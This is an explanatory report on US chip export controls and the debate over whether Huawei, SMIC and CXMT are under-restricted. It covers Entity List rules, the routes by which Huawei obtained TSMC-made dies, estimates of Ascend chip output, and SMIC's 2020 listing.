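# Are Huawei, SMIC and CXMT under-restricted by US chip controls? The debate over which Chinese firms to target

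## How US export controls single out a Chinese chip firm

US semiconductor export controls limit which chips and chipmaking machines companies may sell to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Some controls apply to every buyer in China, while others apply only to firms that BIS names, and the terms vary among those firms. People disagree about whether the strictest terms fall on the right companies. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, records complaints that BIS has been slow to list Chinese firms and close workarounds, as well as complaints that the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry.

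The dispute centres on three companies. Huawei, the telecommunications and electronics group, designs the Ascend series of AI processors. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest foundry, meaning that it makes chips to other firms' designs, and its customers include Huawei. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the working memory of computers, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). Two more firms serve as comparisons: Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes flash memory, used to store files in phones and laptops, and Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry.

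### Chips and the machines that make them

Logic chips carry out calculations and memory chips hold data. DRAM is fast memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, while NAND flash is slower but keeps them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM stacked in layers and mounted beside an AI processor to feed it data quickly. Without HBM, the processor spends much of its time idle. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, a December 2024 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an industry estimate that HBM accounts for about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the HBM market, and Huawei was buying mostly from Samsung at the time of the analysis.

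Chipmakers label each generation of logic chips with a length in nanometres, called the "node". The label no longer measures any one part of the chip, but a smaller number still means smaller, denser transistors. Printing the pattern is the hardest step. Lithography machines project light through a mask onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths can draw finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, with a film of water between the lens and wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds EUV machines, and Chinese factories cannot buy them.

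Multipatterning, which prints a single layer in several passes, lets a factory without EUV make more advanced chips than it otherwise could. The method takes longer and spoils more wafers, but SMIC has relied on it to make 7-nanometre chips for Huawei. Memory makers depend less on EUV. Micron did not plan to start using it until 2025, yet CSIS pointed out that the company was competitive in most of the memory market. A limit on lithography alone therefore hurts SMIC more than CXMT.

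Other machines etch material away, deposit new layers, implant ions and inspect the result. Many work equally well on old and new generations of chips. Export officials call such equipment "node-agnostic", and it causes much of the difficulty in the rules.

### Controls by country, by use and by buyer

BIS controls a sale by requiring a licence for it. The requirement can depend on the item and the destination country, on how the item will be used, or on the buyer, and one order can trigger several requirements.

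A countrywide control covers a specified item going to anyone in China. BIS reserves these controls for goods with little use outside advanced chipmaking and AI, such as EUV machines, the better DUV immersion machines and certain tools that cut the vertical connections through stacked memory. In December 2024 it added HBM itself. Friedman and O'Casey (2024), in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, put the threshold at a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the stack, which all HBM then in production exceeded. CSIS put the effective cut-off higher, at 3.3, which allows exports of the older HBM2 if the buyer does not put it into AI chips. The control also applies to Chinese companies' operations abroad, so Huawei cannot lawfully buy advanced HBM through a subsidiary in Vietnam.

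An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the goods. The central one dates from October 2022. It requires a licence for almost any item under US jurisdiction if the exporter knows that a Chinese factory will use it to make advanced-node chips, which BIS defined that month as:

- logic chips with a non-planar transistor design, or of the 16/14-nanometre generation or below;
- DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less;
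- NAND flash with 128 layers or more.

A non-planar transistor stands up from the surface like a fin instead of lying flat. Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in the memory array. The logic and NAND tests remain in force, but in December 2024 BIS replaced the DRAM test with measures of cell area and density. That change matters mainly for CXMT.

The weak point of an end-use control is that it depends on what the exporter knows or has reason to know. An etching tool for a 28-nanometre line can often serve a 7-nanometre line too, and the seller may be unable to check where it ends up. Industry sources told CSIS that several Chinese chipmakers had obtained US equipment through shell companies and partner firms. BIS responded with eight new "red flags", warning signs that an exporter must resolve before shipping. One is an order for advanced equipment from a factory that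 supposedly makes only older chips.

### What an Entity List entry does

End-user controls apply to particular buyers, and the main one is the Entity List. A seller needs a licence to ship specified goods to any organisation on it. Each entry sets out which goods need a licence and how officials will judge applications.

The additions of November 2026 follow the usual form. BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six other firms in Southeast Asia. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), sending the seven firms any item under US jurisdiction now requires a licence, and applications face a presumption of denial, so officials will normally refuse them. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, made the decision. It cited a "significant risk" of chip diversion but did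 not assert that the firms had diverted any chips.

Case-by-case review is looser than a presumption of denial, and which policy applies to a firm can matter as much as whether the firm is listed. Khan (2020), in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, observed that case-by-case decisions on controlled chip technology for China had mostly ended in approval. One entry can contain both policies. SMIC faces a presumption of denial, but officials use case-by-case review for items bound for its production lines that use 200-millimetre wafers, an older and smaller size.

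In 2018, BIS added Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker, to the Entity List over the alleged theft of trade secrets from Micron. The company had just built a $6 billion plant and was still bringing its tools into use. According to Khan, staff of the US toolmaker Applied Materials left on the day of the announcement, and engineers from KLA, Lam Research and ASML quickly followed. Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019 but later resumed them. It was expanding production of DDR4, a common older type of DRAM, and selling it at a steep discount, according to a 2024 trade-press report quoted by CSIS.

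BIS listed another 140 organisations in December 2024, even though the end-use control already covers any factory making advanced chips. Listing a factory avoids disputes over what it makes, and CSIS thought it would also help the Dutch and Japanese licensing offices, which have fewer staff to investigate end uses. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, an analysis of the same rules, describes the additions as partly a response to companies that had asked for a list their compliance officers could screen against.

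The list also has a gap, because it covers only the companies and subsidiaries it names. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 automatically extended restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed ones, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule that November.

BIS can also bypass the list by sending suppliers "is-informed" letters, which impose a licence requirement on the recipient without the months of work that a new regulation takes. According to *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*, a Reuters report in The Standard, BIS used these letters to restrict sales to Hua Hong in April 2026, and had used them in 2022 for AI chips and chipmaking tools before turning those earlier letters into general rules.

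### Goods made outside the United States

An ordinary Entity List entry applies only to goods under US jurisdiction. It does not cover a Japanese machine that does the same job as an American one, unless another rule brings that machine under US jurisdiction.

Two rules extend US control to products made abroad. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product is controlled if American content makes up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent and in some cases zero. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, a product can be controlled even if it contains no American parts, provided the factory used specified US technology, software or equipment. This second rule has several versions, each with a product scope, which defines the goods covered, and a destination or end-user scope, which defines the recipients covered. A version applies only to sales that fall within both scopes.

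BIS uses footnotes on the Entity List to mark firms that face controls on foreign-made goods. Footnote 1 marks Huawei and its affiliates. After its listing in 2019, Huawei could still have its chips made by foundries outside the United States, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan. In 2020 BIS cut off that supply by claiming control over chips made anywhere for Huawei with US equipment. Footnote 4, introduced in October 2022, applies a similar rule to organisations that BIS links to supercomputing and advanced AI.

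Footnote 5, introduced in December 2024, covers chipmaking tools. A foreign-made tool on the rule's list can fall under US control if it contains even one chip made in a factory that uses US equipment. Nearly all chip factories use some, so BIS treats any chip inside a tool as a red flag. CSIS remarked that the rule could conceivably cover every company's chipmaking equipment worldwide. BIS first applied Footnote 5 to 16 organisations, including SMIC subsidiaries, factories and research centres with ties to Huawei, and one YMTC subsidiary. A parallel rule covers a much shorter list of advanced tools going to anyone in China.

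Both rules work by putting pressure on suppliers in the United States and allied countries, which risk fines and lost business, so they don't depend on Chinese firms obeying them inside China. A large exemption covers shipments from the Netherlands and Japan, on the understanding that those governments apply equivalent controls themselves. South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Israel are not exempt. Rhodium Group therefore judged that the success of the whole package depended on allied cooperation.

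### The same orders from four factories

Suppose four Chinese factories each order a node-agnostic US etching tool, one of ASML's better immersion DUV machines shipped from the Netherlands, and a small US-made spare part. In the last line of the table, the spare part instead comes from Malaysia, contains a chip, and has too little American content to meet the de minimis threshold.

| Order | Unlisted, older chips | Unlisted, advanced chips | On the Entity List | Footnote 5 |
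|---|---|---|---|---|
| US etching tool | No licence | US licence | US licence | US licence |
| Dutch DUV machine | Dutch licence | Dutch licence | Dutch licence | Dutch licence |
| US spare part | No licence | US licence | US licence | US licence |
| Malaysian spare part | No licence | No licence | No licence | US licence |

The older-generation factory can buy the US tool and the US part freely, though the exporter must make sure that the building isn't physically connected to an advanced factory. The end-use control applies to the unlisted advanced factory once the exporter knows what it makes. The listed factory's entry typically covers all items under US jurisdiction, regardless of what the factory makes or whether the exporter knows.

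The lithography machine needs a licence whoever the buyer is, because machines of this grade are under countrywide control. The Dutch government handles the licensing, and the allied exemption means the US rules do not apply, even to the footnote 5 factory. If ASML shipped the machine from a warehouse in Singapore, all four orders would need a US licence. All four orders for the etching tool would also need one if it were an advanced model on the countrywide list.

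Footnote 5 differs from an ordinary listing only in its treatment of the Malaysian part. It gives BIS control over the kinds of foreign-made components the rule covers, which matter because chipmaking tools need constant upkeep. In Rhodium Group's reading, Washington was betting that without foreign servicing and parts, the share of usable chips from China's advanced production lines would fall to critically low levels.

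### Lists that restrict purchases

Two other measures often come up alongside the Entity List, and neither restricts what a Chinese firm can import. The first is the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list after a section of the defence act for 2021. That section only requires the list to be published, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Congress has since added consequences for listed firms, including a ban on defence procurement from them that begins on 30 June 2026, according to TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026).

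The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) places CXMT on the 1260H list for its affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and with the commission that supervises state-owned companies. It lists SMIC because the same commission indirectly owns it. These grounds have little to do with chips, so a listing is weak evidence of what a firm can make or which tools it should be denied. A listing can also be challenged, and CXMT sued in August 2026 to have its name removed.

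Section 5949 of the defence act for 2023 bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC, all of which Congress named in the text. The ban starts in December 2027. It takes customers away from the three firms, but American toolmakers can still supply them as far as the licensing rules allow.

### Where the five firms stand

The US added YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022 but had not added CXMT by September 2025, when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the controls. It restricted Hua Hong by letter, and TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments* (2026) reports that the restrictions cover tools and materials for two of the company's plants. The latest regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and targets AI chips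 and overseas data centres, not the supply of tools to Chinese factories.

| Firm | Entity List | Other export measures aimed at the firm | 1260H list, June 2026 | Section 5949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Since 2019; presumption of denial | Footnote 1; footnote 5 on associated factories | Yes | Not named |
| SMIC | Since 2020; presumption of denial, except 200 mm lines | Footnote 5 on several subsidiaries | Yes | Named |
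| CXMT | Not listed as of September 2025 | None; countrywide and end-use controls apply | Yes | Named |
| YMTC | Since 2022; presumption of denial | Footnote 5 on its subsidiary XMC | Yes | Named |
| Hua Hong | No listing reported | Letters to toolmakers, April 2026 | No | Not named |

### Three senses of "under-restricted"

Calling a firm under-restricted can mean that it faces weaker controls than a comparable firm. CXMT and YMTC both make memory chips and are both on the 1260H list, but only YMTC is on the Entity List. This gap is evidence of inconsistency, though it does not show which firm is treated wrongly, since BIS could also close it by easing the controls on YMTC.

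Calling a firm under-restricted can mean that the controls on it are weaker than its capabilities warrant. Judging this depends partly on what the firm can make and how much its chips would add to Chinese computing power. It also depends on the effects of controls, which experts disagree about. Rhodium Group wrote that US controls had so far sped up China's state-backed drive to replace foreign suppliers. CSIS held that they had badly constrained SMIC's attempt to scale up 7-nanometre production. Someone persuaded by Rhodium Group's finding may accept that CXMT is highly capable and still doubt that listing it would do any good.

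A firm can also be called under-restricted because it gets more than the rules were meant to allow, through shell companies, false statements about end use, or products that fall just short of a threshold. The Congressional Research Service mentions reports that CXMT recalculated its chips' features to come in under the October 2022 limits. A new Entity List entry is one possible remedy for this problem, but tighter definitions or more inspectors might work as well.

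## Huawei: the strictest listing and the suppliers around it

Huawei faces tighter export controls than any other large Chinese chip company because its Entity List entry combines a presumption of denial with footnote 1. People who call Huawei under-restricted usually argue that factories and front companies outside the entry have supplied Huawei with things it could not buy in its own name, and they rarely criticize the entry itself.

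### From the 2019 listing to the Ascend guidance

In late 2018 only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7-nanometre processors, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. Both designed the chips themselves and paid TSMC to make them. The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, at first as a punishment. It accused the company of selling technology to Iran in breach of US sanctions, lying to officials and destroying evidence. Officials' main security worry at that point was Huawei's 5G network equipment, and they turned to its chip design only later.

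The 2019 entry left two supply routes open. Intel, Qualcomm and Xilinx kept selling Huawei the chips they made outside the United States, which the rules did not yet cover. Huawei also replaced American chips with its own designs, using US design software and foreign foundries that relied heavily on US equipment. Industry sources told CSIS that American suppliers were losing more sales to these replacements than to the ban.

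BIS closed the routes in two steps. In May 2020 it claimed control over chips that Huawei or its chip subsidiary, HiSilicon, designed and that foundries made with US technology. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, so it built up a huge stockpile. In August 2020 BIS extended the rule to all chips made with US technology and sold to Huawei, regardless of who designed them.

Huawei's revenue then fell 28.5 percent between 2020 and 2021. The company sold 240 million phones in 2019 and told investors in early 2023 that it hoped to sell 30 million that year. To save its chips for network equipment and premium phones, it sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that Huawei also moved research teams and design expertise to Honor. BIS did not list Honor, which could again license technology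 from American and other foreign firms.

Despite the presumption of denial, the Commerce Department approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for sales to Huawei between November 2020 and April 2021, according to Reuters figures that CSIS cites. In May 2024 it revoked some of the licences still in force, including ones that let Intel and Qualcomm sell Huawei chips for laptops and phones. By then Huawei had found a domestic supplier. Its Mate 60 Pro phone, launched in August 2023, ran on a 7-nanometre processor that HiSilicon designed and SMIC manufactured. US vendors could no longer renew Huawei's licences for their design software, so CSIS thought Huawei had most likely used pirated copies, which controls on suppliers cannot prevent.

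In May 2025 BIS concluded that Huawei had developed its Ascend AI processors in violation of US controls, and warned that using them would be a violation too. The warning builds on the 2020 rule. If a foundry needed a US licence to make a chip for Huawei and did not have one, anyone who knowingly buys or installs that chip is dealing in illegally made goods. A Malaysian data centre that also wants Nvidia chips has much more to lose from this than a Chinese buyer with no American business, so the guidance matters most for exports, which Huawei has postponed. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) named Malaysia and Egypt among the markets Huawei was exploring. Four days later Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that the company had put its global launch on hold.

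### The factories next door

*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), an investigation by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Huawei has also been building a chip industry under other names. It describes a state-backed network of start-ups and acquired companies that make logic chips, memory, materials, optics and chipmaking tools. It estimates that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking tools in 2024, which is 27 percent more than in 2023 and up from almost nothing in 2022. That would make the network the world's fourth-largest buyer. Combined with SMIC and CXMT, which both work closely with Huawei, it would rank second, behind TSMC.

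The alleged method is to put an unlisted company beside a listed one. PXW, which makes advanced logic chips, was on the Entity List. Across the street, Pengjin High-Tech, an unlisted start-up working on gallium nitride chips, was building a cleanroom. Pengjin could import almost any Western tool that wasn't on the short list of tools restricted across China, including tools that a 7-nanometre line needs. Another unlisted company, Pensun, had a new factory next to one of SMIC's.

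Patel and colleagues relied on satellite photographs and corporate ownership links. This evidence shows that neighbours could share tools, but it does not document any tool moving between them. The $7.3 billion figure is SemiAnalysis's own estimate. The Congressional Research Service offers further support, citing experts who say that Huawei built Ascend chips at factories that BIS had been told about but had not listed.

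BIS listed some of these partners in December 2024, five weeks after the SemiAnalysis investigation. The 140 additions included Pensun, the memory developer Swaysure and SiCarrier, which builds chipmaking tools for Huawei's network. The footnote 5 rule of the same month also narrowed a gap in the controls on chipmaking tools. Patel and colleagues had pointed out that Lam Research, an American toolmaker, could not send a certain advanced etching chamber to China from its US factories but could lawfully sell it from Malaysia, even to a listed customer, as long as no Americans took part.

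Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that these listings did not stop the expansion. They put Huawei's total tool purchases at more than $9 billion and said some of its factories still faced no export controls. They also cited reporting that these factories could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. There is little sign of that so far. In a 2026 study of Huawei's plans, the research group Epoch AI still treats SMIC as the manufacturer of the current Ascend chips and the next generation.

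SemiAnalysis proposed updating the Entity List every month and presuming that imported tools are for restricted purposes until the buyer proves otherwise. It also suggested a zero de minimis threshold for the Huawei network, which would give Washington control over any foreign tool with American content. Patel and colleagues conceded that this would anger allies, above all the Netherlands, and provoke severe Chinese retaliation. It would also encourage foreign toolmakers to design American parts out of their machines.

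American toolmakers were lobbying in the opposite direction. Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Alex Padilla, both of California, had written to the Commerce Department, warning that some companies risked a "death spiral". Patel and colleagues answered that toolmakers' revenues had stayed near record levels in the two years after the October 2022 controls, and that their profit margins had grown, mainly because of China. These figures are good evidence that the controls then in force did the companies little harm, but weaker evidence about stricter controls, because they also show how much Chinese business the companies still had to lose.

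### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

The largest known breach of the Huawei controls happened in Taiwan. In 2023 and 2024 Huawei obtained millions of Ascend dies from TSMC through a front company, Sophgo, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026). A die is a single piece of silicon that a packaging company later joins to memory to make a finished processor. Sophgo is a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines. It denied any business relationship with Huawei, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

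SemiAnalysis sharply raised its estimate of how much TSMC silicon Huawei had obtained. In October 2024 it wrote that the volume was thousands of wafers, which it called relatively low compared with SMIC's production. A year later Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million dies. They also estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. The 910B uses one die and the 910C uses two, so even if every processor shipped in 2024 had been a 910C, the shipments for both years would have needed about 2.5 million dies. The TSMC dies could therefore have covered Huawei's whole output for those two years, although Huawei also used dies from SMIC. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC silicon inside the 910C.

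Ascend output in those years is therefore a poor guide to what China could make without help. The 2020 rule already prohibited the sales, so the wording of Huawei's listing did not cause the worst failure. It happened because TSMC did not know, or did not find out, who the customer was.

Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei still uses shell companies to have TSMC make the switches that connect its AI processors, as well as a 5-nanometre server processor. They offer less evidence for this than there is for the Ascend dies.

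### What foundries must now check

In October 2023, BIS gave foundries a list of red flags to help them spot restricted designs. It also began to require licences for controlled chips going to any company headquartered in China, wherever the company operates, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. These measures still depended heavily on customers telling the truth, because a foundry receives a design file and the customer's account of what the chip is for. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*, BIS worried that some designers had misstated both the performance and the intended use of their chips.

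The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), often called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, moved the burden of proof in January 2025. When a foundry or packaging company exports an advanced logic chip, BIS now presumes that it is an AI chip for data centres, which would put it under the strictest licensing terms. The exporter can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

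- the designer is on a BIS-approved list or has "authorised" status, a temporary substitute;
- the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors;
- a packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the same thing.

Authorised status comes with quarterly reporting duties. Designers who gained it after 13 April 2026 lose it 180 days after they apply for full approval, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. Under these terms, TSMC could not have sent Sophgo bare dies based on Sophgo's own description.

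For more than a year it was unclear how far the foundry rule applied. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that the Biden administration had issued alongside the foundry rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to BIS in the summer of 2026 that the announcement had created a possible loophole, because foundries might conclude that they could ship advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China without any of the new checks. He acknowledged that many companies already read the foundry rule as still in force, but he wanted BIS to confirm it.

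BIS responded with its November 2026 regulation, which rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the presumption and narrowed the ways to overcome it. The change affects designers in places where AI chips need a licence, which now include Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A designer's remaining options depend on where it or its ultimate parent is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Korean reporter 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, described the main effect as a sharp cut in the fast track through approved packaging companies. The aim is to stop Chinese firms from ordering advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. Part of the burden falls on Samsung's foundry and on South Korean packagers, which had used the fast track for legitimate designers.

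### Ascend beside Nvidia

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed recent comparison of the two companies. It measures a chip's arithmetic speed in petaflops, or quadrillions of operations per second, using the 4-bit numbers that AI models increasingly use. To add up different kinds of chips, it converts each into an equivalent number of H100s, the Nvidia processor that first shipped in 2022.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
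|---|---|---|
| Chip compared | Ascend 950 | B300 |
| Peak 4-bit speed | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 or 4 terabytes per second | 8 terabytes per second |
| Units, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Units, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total computing power, 2026 | 880,000 H100-equivalents | 23 million H100-equivalents |

On these figures, Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, or 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals. This compares only rated speed, and Epoch thinks Huawei's less mature software makes the real gap wider. The gap between individual chips is narrower after accounting for price. If an Ascend 950 costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, as Epoch assumes, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, compared with nearly 7 times as much per chip, and the two offer equal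 memory bandwidth per dollar.

Epoch estimated Huawei's output from its memory supplies, since high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits production. The estimate includes 750,000 processors with slower conventional memory, 430,000 with stockpiled or smuggled HBM from 2025 and earlier, 240,000 with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM. The exact mix is uncertain, but the total of 1.5 million matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own expectations.

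Forecasts of Huawei's production have a poor record. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, about a quarter of what SemiAnalysis and Epoch later estimated. SemiAnalysis also made too low a first estimate of the TSMC dies, and later underestimated Huawei's ability to adapt. Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models, but Epoch estimates that Huawei is using it in half of this year's processors.

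Huawei has also sped up its plans. Caixin Global's *Huawei unveils three-year AI chip roadmap as Nvidia faces setbacks in China* (2025) put the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. In September 2026 Huawei split the 960 into two chips and moved up both release dates. The version for training models is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the other in the third quarter, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026). When it announced the change, Huawei also admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

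In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) accounted for the faster schedule and still expected Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Huawei is aiming for a sevenfold improvement over two generations. Because SMIC's transistors are only about half as dense as those TSMC makes for Nvidia, most of the gain has to come from larger packages and circuits tuned for low-precision arithmetic. In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, but the first Ascend built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to do the same.

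Comparing single chips understates Huawei because it leaves out large systems, where Epoch AI considers the company most competitive. Huawei's next system links 8,192 processors into one fast network, against 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. However, distant processors in such a network communicate more slowly than neighbouring ones, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how much this reduces performance.

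### The Horinger data centre

The amount of computing power Huawei has gathered in one place matters for training large models, but production estimates do not measure it. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined this for Epoch AI at Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to infer the electrical capacity of the computers inside. Four buildings had the dense cooling that AI servers need, and three of them appeared to be running, based on signs such as water vapour and moving fans.

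The pictures cannot show which processors are inside, so Cottier and Bye assumed that each building held whatever Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. This gave an estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents in total, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

That was about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The American site has kept growing, and on 27 November Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put it at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. That lowers Horinger's share to about 5.5 percent, or between 2 and 10 percent given the range of estimates for Horinger's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at the Chinese site by early 2028.

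Cottier and Bye thought two other sites in China might match or slightly exceed Horinger. They estimated that Horinger had used 11 percent of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold. Its size therefore depends on how Huawei and its customers distribute their chips among sites, as well as on how many chips they have.

### Other Chinese AI chip designers

Huawei's main domestic rivals face broadly similar rules. BIS added Cambricon to the Entity List in December 2022, and Moore Threads and Biren in October 2023, all with a footnote 4 designation, so foreign foundries need a US licence to make AI processors for them, much as they do for Huawei. Alibaba and Baidu also design AI chips and are not on the list, but the October 2023 rule on companies headquartered in China applies to them, so a listing now makes little difference for the most powerful AI chips.

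Huawei's treatment differs more from that of other Chinese firms when it comes to ordinary chips. Xiaomi and Oppo can have TSMC make their phone processors, but Huawei cannot. Patel and colleagues argued that this indirectly helps Huawei, because TSMC meets much of China's demand for phone chips and SMIC can therefore give more of its limited capacity to AI processors.

Chinese chip designers also compete for the same domestic supplies. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's own factories to free up capacity at SMIC for Cambricon, whose processors are popular with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as rivals expand. New restrictions on Huawei alone might therefore leave China with as many AI chips as before, with Cambricon designing more of them. Restrictions on the shared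 suppliers would affect all the designers.

### Whether low output means the controls work

Many analysts conclude from the same figures that Huawei is restricted enough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that loosening the rules is the greater danger. By its calculation, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

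The Council also writes that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not reach half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's numbers, since a hundred times Huawei's estimated output for 2026 would be 88 million H100-equivalents, close to Epoch's forecast for Nvidia's total output in 2028. The Council must have started from a much lower figure for Huawei. Huawei is still far behind, as the Council concludes, but by less than the Council suggests.

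Some of the strongest support for this view comes from SemiAnalysis, which also wants tighter rules. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026. This estimate is a better test than the ratio to Nvidia, because Nvidia would probably outproduce Huawei even without controls. But it depends on SemiAnalysis's forecasts of SMIC's yields and of a modest increase in the share of SMIC's capacity that goes to Ascend.

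Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links stronger US controls to faster Chinese chip production, and notes that Huawei and Cambricon processors have begun to run popular Chinese models. The evidence is a correlation, and Beijing was already funding chip self-sufficiency before Huawei's listing. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, says that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Such a lead reflects Nvidia's shrinking access to the market as much as Huawei's progress.

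The controls can constrain Huawei even if some restricted memory still reaches it. Epoch estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 Ascend production, or 510,000 of 1.5 million chips, uses foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled. Better enforcement could have prevented some of that production, although part of the stockpile dates from before the HBM controls took effect. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. After that, Huawei's output will depend mainly on how much SMIC and CXMT can supply and how much memory smugglers can still bring in.

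## SMIC: different rules for different factories

SMIC makes the Ascend processors that Huawei can no longer order from TSMC, so any limit on SMIC's advanced factories also limits Huawei. SMIC also makes older chips for civilian products. Since 2020, BIS has tried to hold back SMIC's advanced production while letting American companies supply much of its other production. Critics in Congress say that nobody outside China can check which factory ends up using the goods.

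SMIC's *Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation Responses to Media*, a 2020 statement, lists chip factories in four cities. The factories in Tianjin and Shenzhen used 200-millimetre wafers. Beijing had two factories for 300-millimetre wafers, the size used for advanced chips. Shanghai had factories of both sizes, and SMIC was building another there for its most advanced work.

### The listing of December 2020

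American officials once treated SMIC as a trusted customer. In 2007 BIS gave it "validated end-user" status, which lets approved companies receive certain goods without a separate licence for each sale, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Gallagher Urge White House to Rectify Commerce's Export Control Failures*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put SMIC and ten related companies on the Entity List on 18 December 2020. Its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) cited China's doctrine of military-civil fusion, under which civilian industry is meant to strengthen the armed forces, and evidence of dealings between SMIC and "entities of concern" in the Chinese defence industry. It neither named these entities nor described the evidence. Representative Michael McCaul and Senator Marco Rubio considered the ties well documented. They pointed to the Pentagon's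 designation of SMIC as a military company that month and to research by SOS International, a private firm.

The presumption of denial in SMIC's entry covered only items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below, including EUV technology. Officials would review licence applications for everything else case by case. BIS said it wanted to keep key technology from supporting China's military modernisation. A former senior Commerce official later told Reuters that the policy towards Huawei and SMIC had achieved this without needlessly harming other American exports.

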